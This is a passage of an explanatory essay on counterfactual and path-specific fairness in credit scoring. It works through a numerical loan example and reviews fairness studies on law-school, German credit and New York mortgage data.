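Researchers sometimes copy causal arrows from earlier work without arguing for them. To replicate an earlier study, Mahajan draws country of residence as a cause of gender for a well-known income dataset. Anyone who thinks low pay is part of belonging to a group, rather than an effect of it, will also reject the arrow from group to income.

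### Separating direct from indirect effects

Counterfactual fairness, as first defined, treats every influence of the protected attribute as unfair. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, consider this too strict. For example, they regard the effect of sex on Berkeley admissions through choice of department as fair. Kusner and colleagues allow for the same judgement in a supplement to their paper. Whether an influence is fair can also depend on the setting. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) note that a fitness test may be a legitimate requirement for a construction job but not for an accounting job, even though sex affects the test results in both cases.

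To remove some influences and keep others, the analyst has to measure them separately. Let Y be an outcome and M a mediator, let M(a) be the value M would take in group a, and let Y(a, m) be the outcome in group a with the mediator set to m. The total effect of group then splits into two parts:

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

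E is the average over applicants. The direct effect comes from changing the group while giving everyone the mediator they would have had in group 0. The indirect effect comes from changing only the mediator while keeping the group at 1.

At Ana's lender, let the debt ratio be the outcome and income the mediator. If the background variables average zero, the average debt ratio is 35 in group 0 and 44 in group 1. If people in group 1 had the incomes they would have had in group 0, their average debt ratio would be 60 − 25 + 4 = 39. The direct effect is therefore 39 − 35 = 4 points, and the indirect effect is 44 − 39 = 5 points.

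Nobody observes the 39, because it combines one group's treatment by lenders with the other group's pay. Nabi and Shpitser explain such combinations with the example of smoking, which delivers both nicotine and smoke. Someone wearing a nicotine patch gets as much nicotine as a smoker but no more smoke than a non-smoker. For Ana, the equivalent would be for employers to treat her as a member of one group while lenders treat her as a member of the other.

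Estimating the two effects from data requires further assumptions, notably that no unrecorded factor affects both the mediator and the outcome. If the data and assumptions cannot determine an unfair effect, Nabi and Shpitser would rather admit failure than apply a makeshift correction that might leave the discrimination in place.

### Ana's score, path by path

Path-specific fairness forbids the influence of the protected attribute along some paths and permits it along others. In Chiappa and Gillam's definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along the unfair paths only. Kusner and colleagues' version keeps the features that lie on no unfair path at their recorded values, written z, and otherwise repeats Definition 5:

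P(Ŷ(a, z, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, z, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Suppose the lender regards income as a legitimate ground and objects only to the extra 4 points of debt that Ana's group carries at any given income. The unfair path is group → debt ratio → score. Income isn't on it, so it stays at 42. Ana's own U₂ is still −2, and her debt ratio without the 4 points is

60 − 0.5 × 42 − 2 = 37

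Ana's score is 84 − 37 = 47, and the lender would still refuse her. Under the narrower standard, the refusal is therefore fair to her, even though her score is 4 points too low. Under the full counterfactual, she would score 72 and get the loan.

In a linear model, the effect along each path is the product of the weights on its arrows, so Ana's 29 points divide into 20 through income alone, 5 through income and then debt, and 4 through debt alone. Because the 5-point path runs through both income and debt, "permit income but not debt" is ambiguous. Loftus and colleagues discuss a graph of the same shape and permit everything that passes through the first mediator, which for Ana is income and gives a score of 47. A lender could just as well forbid all influence of group through debt. Her score would then combine her actual income of 42 with the debt ratio of 32 that she would have had in the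 other group, giving 84 − 32 = 52.

| Influences the lender considers unfair | Ana's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | refuse |
| Extra debt at the same income | 47 | refuse |
| Everything that passes through debt | 52 | approve |
| Everything that passes through income | 68 | approve |
| All | 72 | approve |

A written policy therefore has to list whole paths, not just acceptable features. Kusner and colleagues' path-specific formula can't express the third row because it can only hold income at one value throughout. That row needs a nested expression of the kind Nabi and Shpitser use, with Ana's income set to 42 when it enters the score and 52 when it determines her debt. A related ambiguity arises in *PopResume* (2026), a study of software that screens job applicants. The study separates job-relevant qualifications from demographic proxies, and since either may influence the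 other, it averages over the two orders in which an analyst could change them.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, describe two starting points for sorting paths. From the "skeptic viewpoint", every path from the protected attribute to the decision is suspect unless it is blocked by a *resolving variable*, one that group affects in a way the analyst accepts. From the "benevolent viewpoint", every path is acceptable unless it passes through a variable the analyst has marked as a proxy. If Ana's lender starts as a sceptic and accepts income, only the 4-point path remains suspect. If it starts out benevolent and marks debt as a proxy, both paths through debt are suspect, so the starting point alone can determine whether she gets the loan.

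Their formal test for proxies is stricter still. A score passes if setting the proxy P to any value leaves the score's distribution unchanged:

P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′))

A lender that marked debt as a proxy in this sense would have to ignore everyone's debts, whatever their cause. Postcode is a more plausible proxy, but leaving it out of the formula may not be enough. Suppose expensive car insurance in one postcode raises its residents' debt ratios by 3 points. Their scores fall by 3 even if the formula doesn't include postcode, so the lender has to add 3 points to the score of anyone who lives there. As in the red-car example, the model must use a variable to cancel its influence.

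Analysts cannot use a statistical test to choose the labels. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that, even after the labels are chosen, the joint distribution of group, features and repayment is not in general enough to determine whether a score has an unresolved path. Their proof reuses two scenarios from Hardt and colleagues that have different causal structures but produce identical data.

Published analyses also disagree about which influences are unfair. Chiappa and Gillam studied 1,000 German borrowers with sex as the protected attribute. They removed its direct effect and its effect through savings, checking account and housing, but kept its effect through the loan's amount and duration. The corrected model classified 76 percent of the test borrowers correctly, the same as the uncorrected one. Lam, by contrast, counts bank cash flow as a legitimate measure of creditworthiness. Later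 researchers have questioned whether the effect through the loan's amount and duration is fair.

### Loan terms are decisions too

Fairness studies usually treat the amount and duration of a loan as facts about the applicant, like income. Kanubala, Valera and Gupta (2024) argue in *Fairness Beyond Binary Decisions* that the bank sets these terms, so they may be discriminatory. They also argue that the terms affect whether the borrower repays. Their graph for the German data puts the terms, Z, between the applicant's features, X, and repayment, Y. Sex can influence Z directly or through X.

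Let Z(s, x) be the terms the bank gives someone of sex s with features x. For a person whose sex is s, let s′ be the other sex and x′ the features the person would then have had. The difference in terms splits as before:

direct part = Z(s′, x′) − Z(s, x′)

indirect part = Z(s, x′) − Z(s, x)

On the terms their male counterparts would have received, women would have had loans about 20 percent larger and 10 percent longer. The direct part made up about three quarters of the difference in amount and two fifths of the difference in duration. Larger, longer loans are also harder to repay. Kanubala and colleagues estimate that men's terms would have lowered women's odds of repaying by 9 percent, and that women's terms would have raised men's odds by 10 percent. (The odds are the probability of repaying divided by the probability of defaulting.)

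*A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) replaced the linear equations with a neural network and found the same pattern. By its estimates, 8 percent of the men who defaulted would have repaid if they had been given women's loan terms, while 1 percent of the men who repaid would have defaulted. The dataset is small, so the 8 percent represents few people. But if the estimates are roughly right, the men's defaults partly reflect the loans they received, and a score trained on those defaults overstates their risk on other terms.

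The direct and total effects can even have opposite signs. In data from the lender Home Credit, Majumdar and colleagues estimate that women would have received loans about 7,900 rupees larger if the bank had treated them entirely as men. Changing only the direct influence of sex would have made the loans about 800 rupees smaller. The bank seems to have lent slightly more to a woman than to a man with the same features, while women's features led to smaller loans overall. (The paper's text describes the direct effect the other way round, but its figures and its remark about "affirmative" policies fit this reading.)

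Both studies assume that no hidden factor affects the variables in the graph, and that the bank controls the loan terms. But applicants also request particular amounts. If men tend to request larger loans, some of that difference will be attributed to the bank in the models. Records of the amount requested as well as the amount granted would help to separate the applicants' choices from the bank's.

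Loan terms also affect the next application. Suppose Ana once borrowed 30,000 for three years at 15 percent when members of the other group paid 10 percent. Her instalments would be about 72 a month higher, which is 2 percent of her monthly income of 3,500. That loan would account for half of the 4 points of extra debt that her current lender sees. Her debt figure would therefore partly reflect an earlier lender's pricing, even though the current lender may call its use of debt neutral.

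### The racial gap in New York mortgage denials

In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026) tried to measure how much of the racial gap in mortgage denials passes through applicants' finances. The study used 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022, from data that US lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Lenders denied 17.0 percent of the 6,744 Black applicants and 9.5 percent of the 82,721 white applicants. On average, the Black applicants had lower incomes ($144,000 against $205,000), higher debt ratios, and larger loans relative to the value of the home.

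Rajamanickam estimated *interventional* effects, which replace each person's own mediator with a random draw. Let M₀ be a set of finances drawn from white applicants in similar neighbourhoods, M₁ a set drawn in the same way from Black applicants, and Y = 1 a denial:

direct effect = E[Y(1, M₀)] − E[Y(0, M₀)]

indirect effect = E[Y(1, M₁)] − E[Y(1, M₀)]

The direct effect is the difference in outcomes between Black and white applicants whose finances are drawn from the same pool. The indirect effect is the difference in outcomes for Black applicants when their finances are drawn from one pool rather than the other.

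The raw gap was 7.5 percentage points. The model, fitted to a sample of 30,000 applications, estimated a total effect of 7.9 points. It attributed 6.1 points, or about 77 percent, to the indirect effect through finances and 1.9 points to the direct effect of race. Of those 6.1 points, the study assigns 2.4 to the debt ratio, 1.6 to credit scores, 1.4 to income and 0.7 to the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The 95 percent confidence interval for the direct effect runs from 0.1 to 3.6 points, so the effect is barely distinguishable from zero even if the analysis has no other problems.

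The largest problem with the data is that the public mortgage records omit credit scores. Rajamanickam inferred a rough score, in five bands, from the lender's interest rate if the loan was granted and from the lender's stated reason if it was denied. If a lender discriminates by denying a Black applicant and citing credit history, the method assigns a low score and counts the denial as an effect of finances. Overcharging has a similar result, because the high interest rate looks like evidence of bad credit. This part of the error causes direct discrimination to be counted as an indirect effect.

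Another part of the error may work in the opposite direction: if the inferred bands miss real differences in credit history, some of what looks like a direct effect of race is due to those differences. The inferred scores of Black and white applicants differ by only 0.18 of a band on average, while Bakker and colleagues found a national gap of 98 points in actual scores. The gap may well be smaller among mortgage applicants, who are a selected group. Rajamanickam describes the inference as ordinary measurement error that probably makes the indirect effect too small, but that description doesn't fit an error that depends on the lender's decision.

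The method can also fail when hidden factors, such as inherited wealth, affect both an applicant's finances and the decision. Rajamanickam says it still works then, but an invented case that satisfies all the study's stated assumptions shows otherwise. Half of each group has no savings, the lender denies exactly those people, and the data omit savings. Nobody in group 0 has heavy debts, while in group 1 the people without savings do. Neither group nor debt affects any decision, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero. But among applicants with light debts, the lender denies half of group 0 and nobody in group 1, so the study's formula would give a direct effect of −50 percentage points and an indirect effect of +50.

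The missing condition is that no unmeasured factor affects both mediator and outcome. *Nonparametric causal mediation analysis for stochastic interventional (in)direct effects* (2020) and *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) both list it among their assumptions. In *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding*, Zhang, Shan and Li (2026) confirm that earlier methods can give biased estimates when such a factor is itself an effect of group and goes unrecorded. They propose a method to avoid this bias, but it needs two imperfect measurements of the hidden factor, which the mortgage study doesn't have.

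Rajamanickam also presents the 1.9 points as a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination, meaning that the natural direct effect must be at least as large. The argument assumes that worse finances never help an applicant. That isn't enough, as another invented case shows:

- Half of the applicants would have heavy debts in either group, and the lender denies them whatever their group.
- The other half would have light debts in group 0 and heavy debts in group 1. The lender denies them only if they have heavy debts and belong to group 1.

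If everyone has the debts they would have had in group 0, changing their group alters no decision, so the natural direct effect is zero. The interventional effect is calculated by assigning those debts at random. Half of the second type of applicant then receive heavy debts, and the decision on them depends on group. This half makes up a quarter of all applicants, so the interventional effect, the supposed lower bound, is 25 points when the true value is zero. *Detecting and Understanding the Difference between Natural Mediation Effects* (2024) gives the exact condition under which the two kinds of effect agree. The condition concerns how variables covary across people, which an assumption that worse finances never help does not determine.

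The study's final formula for the direct effect is the same as Nabi and Shpitser's formula for the natural direct effect. If no hidden factor affects both finances and decisions, the formula gives the natural direct effect exactly, so a bound is unnecessary. Otherwise, it may measure neither the study's direct effect nor the natural one.

The random draws also change what the indirect effect means. Suppose belonging to a group raises debt only for some people, and debt affects the lender's decision only for others. Group membership then changes no one's decision through debt, but the interventional indirect effect can still be above zero because the random draws assign some people's debts to others. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) shows that the measure can fail in this way, but also reports the reply that such a complete separation would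 be extremely unusual.

Finally, the graph treats the racial make-up and income of an applicant's neighbourhood as preceding race, so the analysis compares applicants from similar areas. Segregation suggests that race influences where people live, which would mean drawing an arrow from race to neighbourhood instead. Rajamanickam acknowledges that this change would enlarge the indirect effect and shrink the direct one.

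We can conclude only that Black applicants were denied more often, that their recorded finances were weaker, and that adjusting for those finances in a statistical model accounts for most of the gap. The 77 percent figure is not a reliable measure of how much of the gap passes through finances, and it cannot show that this share is fair.

### Is income a legitimate path?

The main argument for permitting income is that people repay loans out of the income they actually have. Ana might have earned 52 thousand in the other group, but she will pay her instalments out of the 42 thousand she earns. If she can't afford them, approving the loan will leave her with a default on top of low pay. Similarly, Nabi and Shpitser consider it legitimate for an employer who is hiring to look at characteristics that matter for the job, even if they are correlated with sex.

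Another argument concerns who is responsible. Tang and colleagues distinguish corrective justice, which requires a wrongdoer to compensate the victim, from distributive justice, which concerns how a society distributes benefits. If employers underpaid Ana, corrective justice gives her a claim against them. But the lender did not cause her loss, and if it made up for that loss, its shareholders or other borrowers would pay.

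On the distributive view, credit is one of the benefits to share out, and Ana's claim to it doesn't depend on anyone having wronged her. If a lender permits the income path, she is refused a loan on top of losing wages. Some egalitarians accept unequal results that come from people's responsible choices, but Ana's loss of 10 thousand comes with her group. A decision to work longer hours would be part of U₁ in her equations. U₁ also includes luck, such as an illness that kept someone from working, and an egalitarian who objects to bad luck would want to discount that too.

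The Berkeley example supports treating income as a fair influence less than it may seem to, because people don't choose to be paid less for the same work in the way that applicants chose their departments. Income differences may still reflect both choice and unequal pay, since an occupation is partly a choice. An analyst who thinks the difference matters can add occupation to the graph and judge its path separately from unequal pay within an occupation. This needs better data, and critics will reply that discrimination also influences which occupations people choose.

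A feature isn't necessarily a fair influence just because it is financial. Lam considers rent, utility payments and bank cash flow to be measures of creditworthiness and therefore legitimate inputs, but concedes that models built on traditional credit data may pass on historical discrimination.

The affordability argument is convincing when the question is how large an instalment Ana can pay. It doesn't follow that the lender has to refuse her, because it could offer a smaller loan. The argument is weaker if the lender uses income as a general sign of reliability, since a low wage that results from an employer's prejudice is weak evidence of whether someone keeps up with affordable payments.

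A lender can have a good reason to use income and still give it too much weight. Ana's lender awards 2 points for each thousand of income. If repayment records supported only 1.5, then 5 of the 20 points she loses directly through income would have no basis in risk. A path-specific test that permits income would still allow all 20, because it checks which path an influence takes, not how strong it is. A lender that permits the path should also check the weight on income against repayment records.

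## Building a credit score that meets the criterion

After drawing its graph and deciding which influences to forbid, a lender still has to build the score. If it forbids every influence of group membership, as the original definition does, then by Lemma 1 it can safely use any input that group membership does not cause. Kusner and colleagues describe three ways of finding such inputs, which they call levels. Each level assumes more than the last but lets the lender use more of the information in an applicant's file.

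### Three levels of assumptions

Level 1 uses only recorded features that group does not affect. The analyst has to know which features come after group in the causal order, but needs no equations or unobserved variables. However, few features qualify. At Ana's lender, group affects both income and debt, so a Level 1 score would be the same for everyone. Of the features recorded for the typical consumer loan described above, only age would qualify, and age is itself a protected attribute.

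Level 2 adds unobserved variables that the analyst believes influence the recorded ones. For a loan, this might be a trait K, financial reliability, that helps people earn more and borrow less. The file gives only partial evidence about K, so the analyst works with a probability distribution. Suppose that U₁, the part of income that group does not explain, equals 8K plus luck. Suppose also that K and luck are normally distributed with means of zero and standard deviations of 1 and 6. Ana's U₁ of 2 means that she earns slightly more than her group's average. This is weak evidence of reliability, so her estimated K is only 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

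Level 3 assumes that the background variables and the equations together determine every feature exactly. The usual choice is an additive model, in which each feature is a prediction from its causes plus an error term. These error terms, or residuals, become the inputs to the score. Ana's U₁ of 2 and U₂ of −2 are residuals. Level 3 discards the least information, but it assumes that a person's residuals would be the same in the other group.

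Level 3 therefore keeps Ana's luck fixed as well as her lasting traits. If an unexpected car repair raised her debt, the calculation assumes that her car would also have broken down had she belonged to the other group. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) instead keeps only an underlying trait fixed and draws the luck again at random. Its example of luck is a neighbour who distracts a pupil from homework.

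### FairLearning, step by step

Lemma 1 does not determine the weights of the safe inputs. Kusner and colleagues' algorithm, FairLearning, learns them from past outcomes. For a lender, it requires a causal model and data on past loans, with each borrower's group a, features x and repayment outcome y.

1. For each past loan, draw several values of U from P(U | x, a), the distribution that the causal model implies for a borrower with that file. If the distribution has no simple formula, the analyst can draw from it with a simulation method called Markov chain Monte Carlo.
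2. Replace each loan with several copies, one for each value of U drawn.
3. Fit a model that predicts y from U and from any recorded features that group does not affect. Logistic regression or a neural network will do. The fit minimises the average error over all the copies.
4. For a new applicant, draw values of U in the same way, run the model on each and report the average prediction.

At Level 3, the file determines U exactly, so one copy of each loan is enough and the first two steps amount to calculating residuals.

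In the fourth step, the lender needs to know the applicant's group to work out U. A lender that practises fairness through unawareness therefore cannot run the algorithm.

The fourth step also introduces an approximation at Level 2. Lemma 1 covers a score that uses U itself, but the lender reports an average based on what it can infer about U from the file. This makes no difference in the reliability example, because Ana would earn 52 in the other group, again 2 more than the group's average, and the estimate of K would again be 0.16. But if luck affected incomes more in one group, the estimate could change with her group, and the reported score would be only approximately fair.

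### A fair score for Ana and Tom

The lender can build a fair score from its existing formula by recalculating everyone's income and debt with A = 0.5 in both equations:

I = 45 + U₁

D = 62 − 0.5I + U₂

Tom belongs to group 0, earns 46 and has a debt ratio of 35. The table compares his results with Ana's.

| | Ana (A = 1) | Tom (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded income and debt ratio | 42 and 41 | 46 and 35 |
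| Ordinary score | 43, refuse | 57, approve |
| U₁ and U₂ | 2 and −2 | −4 and −2 |
| Income and debt ratio with A = 0.5 | 47 and 36.5 | 41 and 39.5 |
| Fair score | 57.5, approve | 42.5, refuse |

The fair score reverses both decisions. Compared with the ordinary score, it adds 14.5 points for every member of the disadvantaged group and subtracts 14.5 for everyone else. Whether the lender should refuse Tom is a separate question, which depends on the consequences for him, Ana and the lender.

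The value A = 0.5 does not correspond to either group. The two fair scores calculated earlier for Ana used A = 0 and A = 1 instead. The lender would approve both Ana and Tom with A = 0 and refuse both with A = 1. Ana scores 15 points more than Tom whichever value is used, so changing the value has the same effect as moving the cut-off.

FairLearning gives a reason for choosing 0.5. Suppose that repayment, measured on a suitable scale, follows the lender's ordinary formula:

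2I − D = 65 − 29A + 2.5U₁ − U₂

A least-squares model that may use U₁ and U₂ but not A will do best by replacing A with its average among past borrowers, provided that U₁ and U₂ are independent of group. If half of the borrowers belong to each group, the average is 0.5 and the model's prediction is

50.5 + 2.5U₁ − U₂

which is the fair score in the table. If only a fifth of them belonged to the disadvantaged group, the average would be 0.2. Ana would then score 66.2 and Tom 51.2, and the lender would approve both. The definition concerns one person at a time, yet with the cut-off fixed at 50, Tom's loan depends on how many past borrowers belonged to Ana's group.

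The lender loses accuracy by using the fair score. By the same formula, if the two groups are the same size, the score overstates repayment by 14.5 points for everyone in the disadvantaged group and understates it by 14.5 points for everyone else.

The lender could get these scores without knowing that income affects debt. If U₁ and U₂ average zero, it can simply compare each applicant with the average for their group. Ana earns 2 more than her group's average of 40, and her debt ratio is 3 points below its average of 44. Adding these differences to the overall averages, 45 and 39.5, gives 47 and 36.5 again. This works because the equations are linear and the lender rules out every influence of group. For a path-specific score, the lender would need to know that income affects debt.

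### The law-school experiment

In 2017, Kusner and colleagues tested their algorithm on the survey mentioned earlier of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and scores on the entrance exam, the LSAT, with race and sex as protected attributes. They fitted the models on 80 percent of the data and tested them on the rest.

Level 1 was impossible because they believed that race and sex affected both features. For Level 2 they assumed that earlier grades, exam scores and first-year grades depended on race, sex, the student's unobserved knowledge and random variation. For Level 3 they predicted earlier grades and exam scores from race and sex, and used the residuals as inputs. The table gives each model's typical error (root mean squared error) on the test data.

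| Model | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| All features | Grades, exam score, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Attributes dropped | Grades, exam score | 0.894 |
| Fair, Level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, Level 3 | Residuals of grades and exam score | 0.918 |

The better of the two fair models had an error about 5 percent larger than that of the model with all features, and 3 percent larger than that of the model without race and sex. A lender would have more reason to mind this than Kusner and colleagues did, because a default costs the lender money whatever caused it. They were predicting first-year grades, which they believed were themselves biased, so a fair prediction ought to depart from them.

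In the test described earlier, changing a student's race altered both ordinary models' predictions. Nobody can observe the grades a student would have had if they were of another race, so Kusner and colleagues assumed that their Level 2 equations were true and used them to generate the altered records. They did not run the test on the fair models. Those models rely on Lemma 1, which guarantees fairness only if the causal equations are right.

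But the two fair models rest on different equations. At Level 2, race multiplies a student's expected exam score by some factor, while at Level 3 it adds a fixed number of points. If the Level 2 equations are true, subtracting a fixed number of points does not remove the whole effect of race from the exam score. The more accurate fair model would then fail the test that Kusner and colleagues applied to the ordinary models, though perhaps only narrowly.

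### German loans with an invented gender

Szepannek and Lübke (2021), in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*, applied Level 3 to the 1,000 German loans that several of the studies above also used. They worked with a corrected version, because the popular one had errors in 11 of its 20 features. It listed 96.3 percent of the borrowers as foreign workers, for example, when the true figure was 3.7 percent. The field for sex and marital status was beyond repair, since it did not separate single men from women who were not single. (Chiappa and Gillam's 2018 analysis of sex in the German data came before the correction, so its results are doubtful.)

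Szepannek and Lübke therefore dropped this field and invented a gender for each borrower. They labelled borrowers with no current account or an overdrawn one as men, and the rest as women. To weaken the link between gender and account status, they then switched the gender of up to half the borrowers in each group, chosen at random. Their causal graph runs from gender to account status to default, even though they had derived gender from account status, so the study can show how the method works but not whether gender affects account status.

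Their method has three steps:

1. Predict the feature that gender affects, here a numerical risk value for account status, from gender.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual value to get the residual.
3. Fit the credit score with the residual in place of the original feature.

The score was a logistic regression that also used the loan's duration and purpose and the borrower's credit history and savings. Szepannek and Lübke measured accuracy with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of borrowers. They measured unfairness with an index based on the difference between men's and women's approval rates. The first column of the table shows how closely gender and account status were related, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

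| Link between gender and account | Gini, ordinary score | Gini, fair score | Unfairness, ordinary score | Unfairness, fair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.554 | 0.491 | 2.620 | 0.141 |
| 0.67 | 0.554 | 0.563 | 0.732 | 0.053 |
| 0.47 | 0.554 | 0.560 | 0.321 | 0.040 |
| 0.07 | 0.554 | 0.548 | 0.011 | 0.000 |

The fair score seems to lose accuracy only when the link is very strong. When the link is weaker, it sometimes does slightly better than the ordinary score. But only 30 percent of the loans were available for testing, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the Gini coefficient runs from 0.437 to 0.667, so all the differences in the table could be due to chance.

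The unfairness index compares approval rates between groups, so it does not measure counterfactual fairness. It is also lenient, because Szepannek and Lübke count a score as unfair only above 0.25, a rule of thumb borrowed from tests of whether the population a scorecard is used on has changed. Approval rates of 74 percent for one group and 50 percent for the other would give an index of almost exactly 0.25.

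Their figures also show a problem with using residuals for categories. When the link is complete, the average risk value for account status is about −1.11 for women and 0.61 for men. A woman with less than 200 marks in her account has a value of −0.44, so her residual is 0.67. A man with the same residual would have a value of 1.28, but the riskiest account status in the data has a value of only 0.72. No account status matches her counterfactual, so the additive model cannot be right for her.

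The fair score also assigns different points to the same account status depending on the borrower's gender. In one of the simulated datasets, having no current account takes 34 points off a woman's score and 13 off a man's. The gap is about 20 points for every account status, which on this scale represents a doubling of the odds. Szepannek and Lübke warn that a lender may find this hard to explain to customers. A lender may have the same difficulty explaining the 14.5 points that Ana gains and Tom loses.

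### Penalising the direct effect in training

Instead of changing the inputs, a lender can change what the model optimises. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Removing Direct Effects through Regularization*, add a penalty for unfairness to the model's ordinary prediction error:

total loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × penalty

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much fairness counts. To calculate the penalty, the analyst first estimates from each person's features how likely they are to belong to the disadvantaged group. In every round of training, a regression compares the model's scores for people in different groups who have the same estimated probability. The penalty grows with the gap between their scores. The lender needs to know people's groups during training but not when it scores new applicants, which makes this method easier to use than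 FairLearning.

The method meets only a narrower standard, though Di Stefano and colleagues call it counterfactual fairness. They imagine changing a person's group while "all other factors had remained the same". They consider income a fair feature, so the method leaves in place any disadvantage that reaches the score through income. If repayment depends only on income and debt, and the lender accepts both as fair, group has no direct effect to remove, so Ana keeps her score of 43.

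The three researchers worked at Experian, a credit bureau, and tested the method on 71,809 of its private customer records. They used age, divided at 50, as the protected attribute. The model approved people whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85 percent. The table shows the results without the penalty and with the penalty at its highest setting.

| Model | Approved customers who repaid | Gap in approval rates |
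|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 96% → 89% | 28 → 9 points |
| Logistic regression | 86% → 85% | 5 → 4 points |

For the boosted trees, the share of approved customers who defaulted rose from 4 to 11 percent. Most lenders would consider that a large increase, although Di Stefano and colleagues describe the losses in performance as small. Logistic regression with no penalty had a smaller approval gap than the trees had with the strongest penalty, so a lender worried about the gap could first try a simpler model.

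### Averaging over both groups

Another family of methods calculates a person's counterfactual file and combines it with the actual one. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of these. The first, *counterfactually fair representations* (Zuo and colleagues, 2023), converts both files into numerical summaries, averages the summaries and makes one prediction from the result. The second (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) makes a prediction for each file and averages the predictions, weighting each by the share of people in the group that file represents.

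Both methods are fair because a person has the same set of files whichever group they actually belong to. Averaging Ana's two files gives an income of 47 and a debt ratio of 36.5, which gives a score of 57.5. Averaging her two scores, 43 and 72, also gives 57.5. The two methods and the A = 0.5 score all give the same result because the lender's formula is linear and the groups are the same size.

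If the formula isn't linear, the result depends on what the lender averages. Ana and Tom would each be refused in one group and approved in the other, since Tom would score only 28 in the disadvantaged group. If the lender averages their scores, it approves Ana and refuses Tom. If it averaged the decisions, both applicants would fall halfway between refusal and approval, and the lender might have to decide by lottery.

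*CAFP* (2026), short for Counterfactual Averaging for Fair Predictions, applies averaging to a finished model without retraining it. One of its tests uses the German loans and treats age, split at 25, as the protected attribute. The method aims to reduce disparities between groups, so success would not show that any individual's score is fair.

### Fair ranges instead of single scores

Guldogan and colleagues' own method produces a prediction set, a range of outcomes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. The standard technique, conformal prediction, measures a finished model's errors on people who were not in its training data, then makes the range for a new person wide enough to cover 90 percent of such errors. The resulting ranges can be unfair. With a margin of 20 points on either side, Ana's range would run from 23 to 63, but if she belonged to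 the other group it would run from 52 to 92.

The fair version removes the difference by measuring the error of each possible outcome against both of the person's predictions and combining the two errors, for example by averaging them. An outcome of 50 is 7 points from Ana's actual score of 43 and 22 from her counterfactual score of 72, so its average error is 14.5. If the method accepts average errors of up to 20, Ana's range is 37.5 to 77.5 in either group.

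Guldogan and colleagues prove that the ranges are counterfactually fair and contain the true value at the stated rate. To prove fairness, they assume that U is independent of group and that the analyst can recover U exactly from a person's group and features. They prove the rate only for applicants as a whole, so the ranges could miss the true value more often for one group than for another.

The method does not require the underlying score to be fair, which helps a lender that cannot retrain a model bought from a vendor. But the lender must then base its decisions on the range, not the score. Ana's range includes the cut-off of 50, so the lender would need another rule to decide whether to approve her.

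### Enforcement limited to permitted mediators

The most elaborate of the new methods is designed to enforce a lender's policy on which influences are acceptable when no single organisation holds all of an applicant's data. In *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank with account histories, an employer with income records and a credit bureau with risk indicators. The three train a lending model together without sharing their raw data. The policy classifies each feature as unaffected by the protected attribute, a permitted mediator or a forbidden proxy.

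The method copies each applicant's file and, in the copy, moves only the permitted mediators towards values typical of the other group. Training then penalises the model if its predictions for the two files differ. A separate part of the training makes it harder to infer the protected attribute from the proxies.

Wasif and colleagues' penalty conflicts with the usual meaning of "permitted". If a lender permits group to influence the score through income, Ana's score may differ between the groups because her income does. The penalty discourages that difference, since the altered file differs from the original only in the permitted mediators. It therefore tests stability more than path-specific fairness. Wasif and colleagues explain that they want to prevent small changes in these features from abruptly changing the decision, and they do not claim to remove every effect that passes through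 them.

On the German loans, with age divided at 25, the method changed the decision for 0.09 percent of people when it altered their files, compared with 0.68 to 1.56 percent for four other methods. When the data were distributed unevenly among the organisations, the share rose to 0.12 percent for the method and 6.2 to 8.2 percent for the other four. Its accuracy was about 72 percent, roughly a point below the best alternative.

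These results are less impressive than they look. About 70 percent of the loans in the German data were good, so a model that approved everyone would be right about 70 percent of the time and would make the same decision whatever the applicant's age. The experiment also used a statistical screen in place of a real policy. The screen ranked the features by how strongly they were related to age, and the researchers labelled the top 60 percent as mediators and half of those as proxies.

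### A claim about 414 articles

*Towards Fair AI*, a 2025 review by de Castro Vieira, Barboza and colleagues, analysed 34 of the 414 articles returned by its database search and found that "No study in the corpus operationalizes Counterfactual Fairness". Rajamanickam, whose study of New York mortgages appears above, cites this finding but attributes the review to "Alves et al.", describes it as covering all 414 articles, and adds the words "real credit data".

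Szepannek and Lübke defined counterfactual fairness, built a credit score to meet it and fitted that score to real loans from the German Credit data. De Castro Vieira and colleagues cite the study as an example of causal methods. But the borrowers' gender was invented, so the study does not show that anyone has built such a score for a real protected attribute.

Other work comes close to meeting the criterion. Di Stefano and colleagues used real customers and ages, but removed only the direct effect of age. Wasif and colleagues also used real ages, but tested stability only under limited changes to the file. *Simulating counterfactuals* (2023) comes much closer to the full criterion by comparing each applicant's predicted chance of default across every combination of gender and ethnicity, but its applicants are simulated because real data were not available.

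None of these studies builds a score that removes every influence of a real, recorded protected attribute and then tests that score on real borrowers. De Castro Vieira and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of specifying a full causal graph for credit data. They also report that more than 60 percent of the empirical studies they reviewed rely on the same German loans.

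## Testing how much the verdict depends on unprovable assumptions

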